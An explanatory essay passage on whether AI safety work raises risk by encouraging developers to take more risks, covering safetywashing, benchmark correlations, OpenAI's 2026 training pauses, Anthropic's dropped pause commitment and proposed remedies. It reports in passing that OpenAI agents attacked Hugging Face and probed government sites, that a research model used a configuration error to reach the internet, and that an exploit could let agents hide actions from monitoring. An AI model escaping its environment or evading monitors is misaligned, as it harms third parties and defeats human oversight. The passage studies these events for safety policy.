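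*Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that safety research can also raise the risk by slowing some companies down. Without regulation, only cautious companies adopt costly new safeguards, so they fall behind and more reckless companies take the lead. The post concedes that its weakest premise may be that cautious companies develop AI more slowly. That premise is more convincing for lengthy tests than for techniques such as RLHF, which also make a product more useful and so might help a cautious company compete.

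### Safetywashing

In all these arguments, the safety work does what it is meant to do. Safetywashing means presenting work or products as making AI safer when they do little or nothing to make it safer. Scholl (2022) proposed the word in *Safetywashing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, by analogy with greenwashing, though one commenter remembered hearing it among AI ethics researchers in 2018. As an example of greenwashing, Scholl described how Chevron reportedly spent little on maintaining its two-acre butterfly preserve and many millions on television advertisements about it. In AI, Scholl pointed to a new company that planned to train models to operate every software interface in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl guessed that the project would make it harder to keep advanced AI safe.

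Guest and colleagues explain why companies might settle for looking safe. It can improve their reputation and help them avoid regulation or boycotts, and it may be cheaper than being safe. But it also makes it harder for everyone, including the people who decide on deployment, to know how dangerous a system is.

Trammell's model can illustrate the harm safetywashing does. Suppose the real amount of safety work, S, is 2 and k is 1. A developer who knows this chooses a capability of 1, and the chance of survival is 0.61. If safetywashing convinces the developer that S is 4, it chooses a capability of 3, and the chance of survival drops to 0.22. Had the extra safety work been real, the chance would have been 0.47. Limiting capability to 3 would not reverse the drop. Under that limit, a real increase in S to 8 would raise the chance of survival to 0.69, but if the developer wrongly believes that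 S is 8, the chance stays at 0.22.

People can also mistake progress in capability for progress in safety without anyone trying to deceive them. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI models. It combined each chat model's results on twelve tests of general ability into one capability score, then measured how closely that score tracked the model's results on safety benchmarks. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational questions used to measure alignment with human preferences, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The average correlation between ordinary capability tests was about 0.68, so MT-Bench was measuring much the same thing as those tests. A company could raise its score by training a larger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety.

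The models with higher scores may still have been safer. Ren and colleagues note that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents, although they could do more harm if someone misused them. But a high score on such a benchmark is poor evidence that a company has done anything for safety beyond making its model more capable. Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a new safety benchmark also report how closely it tracks general capability.

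Honest research on a real problem can mislead people too. In an October 2025 interview excerpted in *Quotes*, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic said that alignment research might "work fine" and still give people a false sense of security, leading them to move on to other things too early. He also worried that a promising method might crowd out another approach that would have worked.

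## Whether AI developers would respond as the mine owners did

### How much developers are holding back

Before the Davy lamp, gas kept mine owners from working much of their coal, so a safer light could let them send miners in. One commenter on Trammell's model doubted that danger was holding AI developers back in the same way. The argument depends on what the commenter called "meaningful restraint", meaning that developers do far less than they could because they worry about safety. If they are already going as fast as money and computing power allow, safety work cannot speed them up and only makes what they build safer. The commenter saw no such restraint at the time and thought it might never appear.

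Trammell agreed that developers were showing little restraint so far, but saw a good chance that they would show more. Fear could not hold them back much while their systems were neither very capable nor very dangerous. If a system promised enormous benefits but carried a large risk, a developer might badly want to deploy it but not dare to, and safety work could then change its decision. Trammell compared this to heroin, which causes fewer deaths than alcohol, presumably because its dangers put most people off. If someone made heroin exactly as safe as alcohol, Trammell expected it would eventually become more popular than alcohol is now and kill more people.

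The commenter also argued that if developers do hold back, the main danger will come from whichever developer thinks the risk is lowest and goes ahead. Much technical safety work, the commenter said, helps people agree on how large the risks are, which makes such an outlier less likely. Trammell was glad to hear this and said that worry about risk compensation could be a reason to make sure safety work keeps helping people agree.

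### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In July 2026 agents run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It said that securing its research had caused "great cost and delays", and that monitoring a model took about a fifth as much computing power as running it.

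OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in late September. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) explains that a research model had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October with no internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, says that a training job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and that the company can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

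OpenAI held back for a while and went ahead once it had better safeguards, and its written rules work the same way. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may not deploy a model with "High" capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For "Critical" capabilities, it must have safeguards even during development. Under such rules, a new safeguard can allow a model to go ahead, much as the lamp allowed work in the Bensham seam.

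But the restraint was brief. By 11 September, five weeks after slowing Astra's development, OpenAI had launched the model, and heavy use had led the company to stop taking new subscribers for its $200 ChatGPT plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Later that month it held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more persistent in completing tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar", according to the company's head of safety systems (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

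None of this shows that the safeguards led OpenAI to take risks it would otherwise have avoided. Competition from rivals might have led it to resume on 1 October even with weaker defences. Pressure from lawmakers and a shortage of computing power could also have affected the timing. A company responding to safety work as the mine owners did would pause, improve its safeguards and resume, but so would a company that fixed a fault and continued with a plan it had never meant to abandon. Telling the two apart would require knowing how long OpenAI would have waited without a fix. Some safety work did increase restraint, since OpenAI slowed Astra after its own tests of the model's hacking ability.

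### Anthropic's dropped commitment

In February 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, dropped a commitment that had been in its Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023. It had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of dangerous capability. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company made the change because it would fall behind if it paused and others did not, which might leave less responsible developers in the lead. Semafor quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

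The owners at Wallsend opened a dangerous seam because they had a safeguard, whereas Anthropic gave up its commitment partly because it doubted that it could get the safeguards it would need. Anthropic (2026) cites a report in which the research organisation RAND describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". The decision fits the commenter's doubts about restraint better than it fits the comparison with the Davy lamp.

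It is weak evidence even for those doubts. The old policy already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them, and Williams and Freund already thought the company was unlikely to pause. Anthropic also kept the safeguards it had. It has revised the policy several times since, and version 3.3 took effect on 26 May, according to Anthropic.

Anthropic's earlier experience is closer to the history of the lamp. Its policy required certain safeguards before it could launch more capable models, and the company says this pushed it to develop better filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It began using those safeguards in May 2025. But here the wish to release the models led to the safety work. The mine owners got the lamp from outside, so one can at least ask what they did once they had it. When the same company wants to release the product and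 builds the protection, safety work and riskier deployment can increase together even if the safety work doesn't cause the riskier deployment.

### How drivers responded to safer cars

The best-known attempt to measure risk compensation is the economist Sam Peltzman's 1975 study of American car safety rules. Engineering studies had implied that road deaths would be 20 per cent higher without the devices that the rules required. Peltzman used data from before the rules to estimate how road deaths varied with things such as income, drinking and the share of young drivers. He then projected what the death rate would have been without the rules. It was about the same as the actual rate, so he concluded that the rules had not reduced deaths. Over time, deaths among people in cars seemed to have fallen, but pedestrian deaths seemed to have risen, and there were more non-fatal accidents. He took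 this as a sign that drivers felt safer and drove more dangerously.

Peltzman's result depends on his projection, and a modest error in it could hide lives saved. The comparison between states also did not show the same shift in deaths from occupants to pedestrians. Trammell acknowledges that many later studies, including some follow-ups to Peltzman's, found little or no risk compensation, and that safety measures usually do some good when measured. The evidence for a large response is especially strong in NASCAR, the American stock car racing series, where driving slightly faster can noticeably improve a driver's chance of winning, while an ordinary driver gains only a few minutes. AI companies competing to have the best model are probably more like the racing drivers.

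Trammell does not think the null results disprove risk compensation. People would obviously drive more carefully if the law banned seat belts and every steering wheel had a metal spike pointing at the driver's chest. A response may also take years to appear, and a study that ends too early would not detect it. Drivers have to notice that cars have become safer and change their habits, and governments may later raise speed limits.

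The effect may be delayed, but delay can excuse almost any failure to find an effect unless someone says in advance how long it should last. In the coalfields the delay was well under fourteen years, since Buddle could already describe the new and reopened collieries in 1829. AI companies can react faster. If OpenAI needs only weeks to go from new safeguards to more training, researchers should not have to wait decades to see whether better safeguards lead to more dangerous systems. Delay also has a benefit, because accidents are less likely after a system becomes safer and before anyone uses it more dangerously.

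### Who would be harmed

Miners died in seams that the owners had chosen to open. An AI catastrophe of the kind Trammell models would kill the developers too, which ought to make them more careful than the owners were. But this does not prevent risk compensation, because safety work can still lower the chance of survival in Trammell's model even though the developer counts the catastrophe as a disaster for itself.

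Developers who share a risk also may not weigh it properly. A founder might accept a 1 per cent chance of death in exchange for wealth and a place in history. If the same chance applies to all eight billion people alive, it amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and most people had no say in the decision and would get a much smaller share of the rewards.

Another commenter thought that developers and safety researchers wanted much the same things and mainly disagreed about how likely a disaster was. Trammell replied that someone who cares mostly about the next few decades will accept more risk than someone who cares about distant generations, but agreed that differing beliefs about the facts could matter more. If the commenter is right, better evidence of danger could do a lot of good by changing the minds of developers who have underestimated the risk, though it would do little to stop those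 who have judged the risk correctly and are willing to take it.

The division of harm in accidents short of catastrophe looks much more like that in the mines. Reuters reports that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. Those organisations had not chosen how much risk OpenAI should take. A developer could be very careful about human extinction and still accept too many accidents like these.

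### Whether there would be time to learn

The coal industry survived its explosions, and people could study what had gone wrong. Inspectors, second shafts and better ventilation all came after disasters had shown the need for them. If an AI catastrophe killed everyone, no one would be left to make such reforms. Risk compensation is therefore more dangerous for AI than it was for mining, where owners who took too much risk could still reduce it later.

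AI developers have had smaller failures to learn from. OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the attack on Hugging Face and cut training off from the internet after September's much smaller incident. The company expects to have to "hit pause" again as other problems emerge (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). But developers can learn only from failures that someone notices. The outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research found an exploit in OpenAI's internal system that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, though the evaluators had not verified this.

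The pace of AI development also makes it harder to learn how risky models are. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests do not show that it is high either. Laboratory trials could provide more evidence, but they take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. By contrast, most safety lamps in Britain were still Davy lamps in 1868, so fifty years of experience with them still applied.

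### Whether alignment work does more harm than good

Inchul Yum argued in 2024 that alignment was likely to make the world less safe, because AI that does what people want is more useful to criminals and other malicious users. This argument doesn't rely on risk compensation. Yum's main example was language agents, which use a language model to plan and act. Kirk-Giannini replies in *Is Alignment Unsafe?* that many of the harms Yum lists, such as more surveillance, are likely whether or not anyone solves the alignment problem. The list also leaves out catastrophes in which people lose control of an AI system, which alignment work is mainly meant to prevent. To show that alignment does net harm, Yum would have to show that it adds more expected harm from misuse than it removes from loss of control.

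For simplicity, Kirk-Giannini uses as his baseline a world where AI research continues at its normal rate without any alignment strategy. Someone worried about risk compensation would ask whether research and deployment would go at the same rate with an alignment strategy as without one. If alignment work speeds them up, part of the harm from the additional systems counts against it. Kirk-Giannini answers Yum well but leaves this question open.

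The AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that whether technical safety work helps always depends on who uses it. An AI that obeys its user can help the user build a more dangerous AI, and tools for understanding how models work can help developers build new ones faster. Critch thinks that advances in safety and alignment almost always bring powerful AI closer, because companies quickly use them to improve their products. Critch wants researchers to work out who will use their results and how, but does not conclude that they should stop or that faster progress is always bad. One reader objected that work on making AI obedient could be worth doing even without such a forecast, if AI pursuing badly specified goals is a much bigger danger than AI obeying the wrong people.

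Michael Nielsen, a physicist who has written about AI risk, is more pessimistic. Nielsen thinks the basic danger of superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform people at virtually any cognitive task, is the power it would give whoever has it, including the power to make new weapons. In this view, much alignment work speeds up progress towards that power without making the world better able to withstand it. Safeguards may also be easy to remove. Nielsen cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that retraining an openly available model to give far more help with pandemic agents cost only a few hundred dollars.

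Esvelt's result is alarming for models that anyone can download, but it is weaker evidence about models that a company keeps on its own computers. Readers of Nielsen's essay also replied that other defences might only delay the danger, while a superintelligence aligned with the right principles could refuse to develop technologies that human institutions cannot handle. That would be a great benefit if it worked, but the most powerful developers would have to choose those principles, and Critch and Nielsen are right that this choice is not a technical matter.

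### Limits, licences and evidence of risk

Limiting capability is the most direct remedy if developers would use extra safety to justify extra capability. Trammell suggests policies that require more safety work and also cap what developers may build or deploy. Parliament did something similar to prevent crowding out in mines when it required adequate ventilation as well as safe lamps. Guest and colleagues, who favour licensing, also want strong protection for the files that contain a trained model, so that reckless groups cannot steal and deploy it. They want developers to remain able to change or withdraw a system after release, which would make some mistakes reversible.

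Companies have proposed limits of their own. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on the most advanced models. The eventual aim is something like the evidence-based safety arguments used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI also says it will advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when to slow or stop development. Shared rules would address Anthropic's complaint that a company falls behind if it stops alone. In September the heads of both companies were calling for a slowdown, but Condon reports that President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

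Of the proposed remedies, the two sides come closest to agreeing on evaluations, which test models for dangerous abilities. Trammell recommends them where developers underestimate the risk, and the commenter who doubted that developers were holding back valued them for the same reason. Guest and colleagues would bring in outside auditors. Anthropic now promises a public report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. Williams and Freund welcome the reports but point out that the company still largely assesses itself.

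An evaluation can also weaken restraint. If a company has promised to stop when tests show a certain danger, a reassuring result lets it continue, so it has a reason to hope for one. Williams and Freund describe this problem in Anthropic's old policy, which gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because the declaration would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. An outside body that sets the tests and can block a release would not have the same incentive.
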